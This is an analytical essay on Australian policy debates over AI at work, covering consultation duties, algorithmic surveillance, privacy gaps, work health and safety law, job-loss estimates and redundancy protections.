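Few employers' groups oppose consultation itself. The Business Council of Australia told the House inquiry that failing to consult would naturally hurt a firm's performance and reputation. Its *Adopting AI in the workplace* describes best practice as including a workforce that is "skilled, consulted and shares in the gains". Employers' groups object to making consultation compulsory, particularly before the employer has decided anything.

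The disagreement is partly about principle. The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry told the inquiry that the Commission should not interfere with "the right of an employer to manage its own business". Buying equipment has long been a management decision, and the owners bear the loss if it fails. Unions reply that workers bear some of the loss too, as the 45 bank staff briefly did. That seems right, and it justifies listening to them. It is a weaker argument for giving them the final say, because they do not bear the loss when the firm fails to buy a good system.

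More specifically, the Minerals Council expects unions that dislike a proposal to argue that consultation was inadequate and litigate at the Commission, delaying the project. The risk is real, and it grows with the range of systems covered. As the Minerals Council points out, the ACTU argued in October 2024 that AI affecting people's work in any manner is "by its nature high risk", which would include much harmless office software. A threshold based on likely effects, such as job losses or new monitoring, would prevent most of these disputes. Consulting late can also cause problems, as it did when the Commonwealth Bank had to reverse a decision publicly.

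The mining group goes too far when it says that any business introducing new technology would need permission from the relevant unions. A duty to consult earlier, which is all the House inquiry recommended, requires no one's permission. The claim fits the implementation agreements better, although the ACTU wrote of agreements with the "workforce" and did not say that only unions could sign them. Tim Wilson, then the Opposition's industrial relations spokesman, made a similar criticism. Meacham's *Unions call for stricter AI restrictions in workplaces* reports his prediction that the government would try to unionise workers instead of embracing the technology.

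Mitchell argued that even if consultation benefits employers, a law is needed because good employers already consult properly and need protection from those that do not. This argument holds if a firm can gain by not consulting, for example by cutting jobs quickly and leaving the remaining staff to cope. Workers also get some of the benefit of consultation, such as less stress or more secure jobs, so an employer that considers only its own interests will consult less than would be best overall.

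### Parliament, the forum and Labor's platform

The House committee, which had a Labor majority, agreed with the unions on when employers should consult workers. It found that employers rarely consulted in a meaningful way, and one witness called the usual practice "consul-told". The committee acknowledged that consultation was a significant cost to businesses but thought the need for it outweighed the cost. In recommendation 18, it asked the government to strengthen the duty so that employers consult "before, during, and after" introducing new technology, including on whether the technology is fit for purpose. It also asked the government to consider whether the Fair Work Commission and the Fair Work Ombudsman, which advises on and enforces workplace law, had the resources to help.

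Ministers sounded receptive. Ayres said he wanted unions "at the top table", and Andrew Leigh argued in a September 2025 speech published by Treasury (2025) that workers "must have a say in how AI is introduced". The government's formal response of March 2026 was more cautious. It called early, genuine and ongoing consultation essential but did not promise to move the trigger for consultation. It said that significant workplace changes "could include" AI, which does not resolve the uncertainty the committee had complained of. It pointed instead to existing duties and to the employment department's analysis of workplace laws, then under way. The government went a little further as an employer, and was working with unions on guidance for consulting public servants about AI.

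The next step was the AI Employment and Workplaces Forum, chaired by the employment minister, Amanda Rishworth, which first met on 29 April 2026. Its members include the ACTU's secretary and the heads of the main employer groups, and it is to meet at least three times a year, according to HRD's *Government moves to rein in workplace AI*. Its tasks include testing whether current laws are "fit for purpose". A discussion of the legal analysis was scheduled for the second meeting, according to papers from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2026). Marin-Guzman (2026) reported that, on the eve of the first meeting, white-collar unions called for immediate regulation "before the horse has bolted".

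Rishworth ruled out a veto beforehand, though accounts differ on what she meant. HRD took her to mean that unions would get no power to block AI in workplaces. MLex's *Australian government announces AI workplace regulation talks* (2026) quotes her as saying that tripartism "should not involve a right of veto" by those taking part. That wording would also stop employer groups from vetoing a stronger duty to consult. Both readings leave room for earlier consultation.

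Labor took up the question at its national conference in July. The draft platform called for employers to ensure that workers were "meaningfully consulted" if AI would affect their jobs. In *Interview with Sally Sara*, the presenter asks the minister, Rishworth, what this would mean in practice, and she talks about trust and investing in skills. She names no new duty and doesn't say when in a project an employer would have to start consulting. Delegates then agreed to changes to the platform's text on AI, so the draft wording may not be final. They also voted unanimously for a national task force on AI to ensure workplace protections, according to Brown in *'That's not true': Labor's warning to tech bros on AI*. A party platform does not bind employers, however. Sugue reported that in November, Donnelly was still telling Parliament's joint committee on AI that workers faced opaque decisions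 with little meaningful consultation.

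## Surveillance and job losses

The remaining demand attributed to the ACTU in 2023 was for protection against AI-driven surveillance and harm to jobs. Consultation ideally takes place before an employer starts using a system, whereas this demand concerns what happens afterwards. An employer can correct excessive surveillance by changing a target or turning off a tracker, but a worker who loses her job needs money, time and another employer. Australian governments have made some progress on surveillance and workload, mostly through safety law, and much less on redundancy.

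### How monitoring turns into rosters and discipline

Algorithmic management works in much the same way in a bank as in a warehouse:

1. The employer collects data on its workers, such as log-in times, locations, keystrokes and recorded calls.
2. Software converts the data into a measure, for example calls handled per hour or how satisfied a customer sounded.
3. The software compares the measure with a target, or with other workers' results.
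4. A manager, or the software itself, acts on the comparison by allotting shifts, issuing a rating or starting disciplinary action.
5. The employer collects more data to see whether the worker has improved, and the cycle starts again.

An early mistake in automated monitoring can carry through to a worker's final score. Parliament of Australia's *Data, privacy and surveillance*, a chapter of the House inquiry's report, includes an example from the Finance Sector Union. A customer remarks on a recorded call that "unfortunately, the weather isn't great". The software picks out "unfortunately" and rates the conversation as negative, and the worker has to answer for it. The recording is accurate and the target may be fair, but the error occurs when the software classifies the customer's mood from a single word. A manager who sees only the final score has no reason to suspect it.

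The same inquiry heard that some home-care workers clock on and off for each task as well as each job. Their employers track them between clients to check that they follow set routes, and AI alerts a supervisor, who contacts the worker if something looks wrong. A human still makes the decision here, but the worker gets little chance to use her own judgement about, say, staying ten minutes longer with an upset client.

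Rostering software can harm workers even when it doesn't rate them. According to Parliament of Australia's *Impacts of AI on industry, business and workers*, the shop workers' union told the 2024 Senate inquiry that casual staff constantly check an app for shifts they need to get by, including while caring for family.

Most of this evidence comes from unions and labour researchers, and it shows how the harm happens better than how often it happens. The House committee cited surveys suggesting that 60 to 70 per cent of workplaces use digital surveillance, but that could include many offices that only use swipe cards. The Transport Workers' Union said that 18 gig-economy transport workers had died since 2018 because of pressure from AI-managed delivery targets. The count alone does not separate the effect of the software from the effects of low pay per delivery or dangerous roads.

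### Gaps in privacy and surveillance law

The Victorian Trades Hall Council offered the House inquiry a useful way to classify workplace monitoring. Watching a process, such as the flow of goods through a warehouse, is legitimate. Whether it is legitimate to watch how a team or worker performs depends on the context, since the results can support training or unfair discipline. Watching the person, including her health, private life or attitude to unions, is illegitimate. The same data can serve all these purposes, which makes lawmaking difficult. Location records from a delivery van can help find a stolen vehicle but also show which drivers stopped at a union meeting. A sensible law would therefore limit what employers do with data as well as what they collect.

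The House committee found that federal law requires employers to get consent to collect workers' data but does not limit how they use it afterwards. Even that consent may not mean much. Lisa Heap, a researcher at the Centre for Future Work, told the committee that employers often ask workers to sign extremely broad waivers, which software providers then rely on to use the data themselves.

The Privacy Act would normally restrict such uses, but many employers are exempt because they are small businesses. The employee records exemption covers larger private employers when they handle a current or former employee's records for purposes directly related to the employment. The Fair Work Act does not fill the gap, because it mainly requires employers to keep records and contains little about privacy.

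A large company must generally follow the Privacy Act when it handles the CV of the rejected job applicant in the earlier example, because she never became an employee. If she had got the job, she would have lost much of that protection. The exemption may also weaken the disclosure rule that starts on 10 December 2026, since an employer could argue that the Act does not cover automated decisions about its existing staff.

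The exemption still appears to be in force. Parliament did not change it in its first round of privacy reform in 2024, and the government announced no plan to end it when it replied to the Senate inquiry in 2026. Any change would probably have to come through the further privacy bill that the Attorney-General's Department has been consulting on.

Legal protection from workplace surveillance is uneven across the states and territories. The New South Wales Workplace Surveillance Act 2005 generally requires employers to give 14 days' notice before they monitor staff by camera, computer or tracking device, and the Australian Capital Territory has a similar law. Other states rely mostly on general rules about cameras and listening devices. Notice is useful, particularly because Queensland University of Technology researchers found that all but one of the popular monitoring products they examined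 could run covertly. But telling a worker that software scores her calls does not help her challenge the score.

The House committee wanted the government to ban high-risk uses of worker data, including its disclosure to technology developers, and to prohibit its sale to third parties. It also wanted the Fair Work Commission to handle workplace privacy disputes. It called for an explicit ban on surveillance relating to protected attributes such as pregnancy, in response to evidence from the Trades Hall Council that some employers had used software to estimate which workers were likely to become pregnant.

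In July 2026 the Victorian government moved in this direction by proposing tighter controls on biometric monitoring, emotion recognition, covert surveillance and automated decisions that affect workers' rights, according to *AI at work*, a briefing by the law firm Thomsons. Software that marks a call as negative might count as emotion recognition, depending on how the state defines the term.

Hardly anyone defends unlimited monitoring. After the French data protection authority fined Amazon €32 million for excessively intrusive surveillance of warehouse staff, the company told the Senate inquiry that it did not use the technology in Australia and would support "reasonable limits". ACTU delegates had used the same phrase in their 2024 policy, but it commits neither side to much until the limits are specified.

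### Whether all AI at work is high-risk

In 2023 DISR placed software for hiring and evaluating employees in the middle of its three risk tiers. The department had become more cautious by September 2024, when it proposed the ten guardrails. Under its new principles, a system's risk depended on how severely and widely it was likely to affect people's rights, health and safety. CV scanners, automated performance reviews and rostering systems that ignored caring duties could all count as high-risk, but software that filled in payroll details from attendance records probably would not.

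Unions wanted much broader coverage, and the ACTU would have included any AI that affected people's work. In *Victorian Unions' Response to the Proposed Mandatory Guardrails for AI*, the Victorian Trades Hall Council called for compulsory risk assessments of workplace AI, union oversight, penalties for employers who misuse it and a public register of high-risk systems. The council also wanted to ban AI from industrial relations. Taken literally, that ban would stop a union from using a chatbot to prepare a wage claim, though the council presumably did not intend this.

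The Senate committee's position was closer to the unions'. In Recommendation 5 of its November 2024 report, it asked that the definition of high-risk AI clearly include any use "that impacts on the rights of people at work". It reasoned that employers have more bargaining power than workers and know more about how their systems operate. The senators also objected to DISR's payroll example, since a payroll error can leave someone unable to pay rent. They took this as a warning against being selective about which workplace uses deserve scrutiny.

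I think the payroll example shows something else.

The supervision software needs depends on how easily people can discover and correct its mistakes, as well as how much those mistakes hurt them. A payroll mistake is serious, but it appears on a payslip and the worker can claim the money back, whereas an applicant rejected by a CV scanner never sees her score. By the first measure, payroll software needs less supervision than a CV scanner. The senators still have a point, because award pay is so complicated that an underpayment can go unnoticed for years.

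Employers object to a single high-risk label because the uses of AI at work vary so much. The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry told the Senate inquiry that AI was more likely to augment jobs than automate them, and that its safety and health benefits were underappreciated. If a dictation tool carried the same duties as software that selects people for dismissal, firms would spend money assessing harmless products and regulators would have less time for dangerous ones. The ACTU's own examples of good workplace AI support the employers' argument. They included software that helps doctors interpret scans and robot waiters programmed by people with disabilities. Both affect people's work, so both would be high-risk under the ACTU's definition.

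The committee's wording is narrower than the ACTU's and easier to defend, although rosters, leave and pay all involve rights at work. In its reply, the Australian Government (2026) grouped the committee's recommendations by theme and did not accept or reject this one. It had already set the guardrails aside, so there was no longer a high-risk category to define.

### Safety law as the way in

The senators' Recommendation 6, that the government extend work health and safety law to the risks of workplace AI, has fared better. The idea had support well beyond the unions, including from the Human Rights Law Centre and Michael Gately, chief executive of the AI vendor Trellis Data, who thought AI makers should be liable for harm as car manufacturers are for defects.

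Part of the appeal is that the law already exists. Employers must remove or reduce risks to health and safety so far as is reasonably practicable, whether the risk comes from an unguarded machine or an impossible delivery target. The duty protects many contractors as well as employees. Several measures in 2026 built on it:

| Measure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales Digital Work Systems Act | Risks to health and safety from digital systems, including those that allocate work | Passed in February 2026 |
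| Safe Work Australia's guidance on AI | Physical and psychological risks from AI and digital technology | Published in July 2026; guidance only |
| National review of the model WHS laws | Surveillance, work allocation, work intensity and loss of control | Recommendations released in October 2026; not law |

The New South Wales Act creates a specific duty to ensure that allocating work through a digital system does not put workers' health and safety at risk. It also clarifies that the general safety duty covers the use of such systems. The state's work health and safety minister, Sophie Cotsis, said that if businesses delegate tasks to a harmful algorithm, "managers are responsible for the human impact", according to the website Shadow AI Watch. An employer therefore could not blame the vendor's software for a roster that left drivers exhausted. Thomsons gives no start date for these duties,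 which may not have taken effect when the Act passed.

Safe Work Australia, the national body that develops the model laws most states adopt, took a softer approach, telling employers in its July guidance to manage AI risks like any others. It warned that systems which set the pace of work can leave too little time for each task, and that automating routine work can leave people with only the difficult cases. The guidance is not binding in workplaces under Victoria's separate safety law, but OHS Reps' *New Safe Work Australia Guidance*, from a Victorian union site for safety representatives, notes that it forms part of the "state of knowledge" about these risks. An employer will therefore find it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm. The House committee had asked for a code of practice with limits on the use of AI, which would carry more weight in court than guidance.

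The national review could eventually lead to stronger rules. It drew 118 written responses, according to Safe Work Australia's *Best Practice Review of the model Work Health and Safety laws* (2026). The agency reported that unions wanted more rights to consultation and representation, while businesses wanted laws that were easy to understand and suited to their industries. In its submission, the ACTU (2026) sought stronger rights for unions and for health and safety representatives elected by workers.

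According to the ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026), the reviewers recommended a national strategy on AI and emerging technologies, stronger consultation rights and better enforcement. The ACTU welcomed the recommendations and argued that unions should be able to take employers to court when a regulator will not. A strategy does not impose duties on anyone, so ministers would have to agree on changes to the model laws, and each state would then have to adopt them.

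Safety law suits surveillance and workload because both are working conditions that an inspector can examine and an employer can change, for example by lowering a target, restoring a break or ending the tracking of people at home. It is less suited to redundancy, because a worker who has lost her job no longer faces its hazards, and her main loss is income, which safety law does not protect.

Safety law can cover some effects of redundancies, such as damage to people's mental health from a badly handled restructure, or an unsafe workload for the staff who remain. Michael Harmer, a workplace lawyer whose remarks the Senate committee quoted, would extend it to require reasonably practicable steps towards "not just safety, but fairness". That might let a tribunal question the job cuts themselves, but people agree far less about what is fair than about what causes injury.

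### Are one in three jobs at risk?

In December 2024 the ACTU publicised a claim that AI put one in three workers at risk by 2030. Based on the workforce figures that Congress had used, that would be roughly 4.8 million people. The meaning of the claim depends almost entirely on how "at risk" is defined.

Several things must happen before a worker exposed to AI loses her job to it. The software must be able to do some of her tasks well enough for the employer to trust it. Those tasks must make up so much of the job that the employer needs fewer people. The employer must then choose to cut staff rather than expand its output, move people to other work or wait for them to leave. Far more workers will therefore always be exposed to AI than lose their jobs to it. The estimate that Congress cited was likewise a count of people facing disruption, not a prediction that they would all become unemployed.

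Jobs and Skills Australia, the government's labour market adviser, reached a much lower figure in its 2025 study of generative AI. According to the government's summary, only 4 per cent of the workforce worked in occupations highly exposed to automation, which would be fewer than 600,000 people. The agency found no current large-scale displacement and did not expect the most significant effects on employment for at least a decade. The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry cited similar International Labour Organization estimates that AI could fully automate 2.3 per cent of jobs worldwide and boost 13 per cent.

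Jobs and Skills Australia based its 4 per cent estimate on the capabilities of GPT-4, an OpenAI model first released in 2023, and developers have since produced far more capable systems. The estimate is therefore probably too low for the technology employers can buy now, and ministers should not treat it as a ceiling. For the same reason, a forecast of little disruption over ten years deserves little confidence, although this does not make the one-in-three claim a reliable forecast of job losses.

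Both figures also leave out some of the harm. The journalists' and performers' union told the Senate inquiry that displaced workers might crowd into low-paid jobs and push wages down there. Other witnesses worried about entry-level work. If a firm stops hiring juniors because software does their tasks, graduates have fewer ways into work, even though nobody is laid off or receives redundancy pay. Few freelancers could expect a payout either if they lost work to AI. In a survey by the Australian Writers' Guild, 94 per cent of respondents expected AI to harm their livelihoods, although this measures fear and not lost income.

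### Redundancies that unions link to AI

Announced job cuts are more concrete than forecasts, but their cause is often hard to establish. The cuts at Qantas and National Australia Bank that the ACTU raised in November total 3,350 jobs, less than 0.1 per cent of the 4.8 million supposedly at risk. Cuts at only two employers cannot show how many jobs AI has eliminated nationally or support the claim that 4.8 million are at risk.

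An employer's explanation, such as the bank's denial that AI was involved, does not settle the matter. A company may play down AI to avoid a fight with its staff, or exaggerate its role to impress investors. It may also be wrong about its own workload, as the Commonwealth Bank was. Better evidence would be how much work there was before and after the system arrived, and whether the employer later refilled the posts or moved them overseas. Employers hold nearly all of that information, which is a good argument for making them disclose it when they announce large cuts.

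Unions and employers mostly agree on retraining for people who lose their jobs. Bernie Smith of the shop workers' union wanted employers to retrain displaced staff for other jobs in the same organisation before making them redundant. The Chamber of Commerce also called for retraining. The Finance Sector Union was more doubtful, because the jobs most exposed to AI tend to need less education and the people who lose them are unlikely to move into the new AI jobs. The government is offering one million free places in a short online course on adopting AI. The course may help people keep up in their current roles, but it is unlikely to prepare a dismissed call-centre worker for a job as a software engineer.

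A parliamentary inquiry into the National Employment Standards, the legal minimum conditions for employees, may matter more to her. The committee is examining whether the standards, which include notice and redundancy pay, still suit the changing nature of work. More generous redundancy pay would help her whether she lost her job because of AI, a merger or a bad year for the business, and she would not have to prove the cause.
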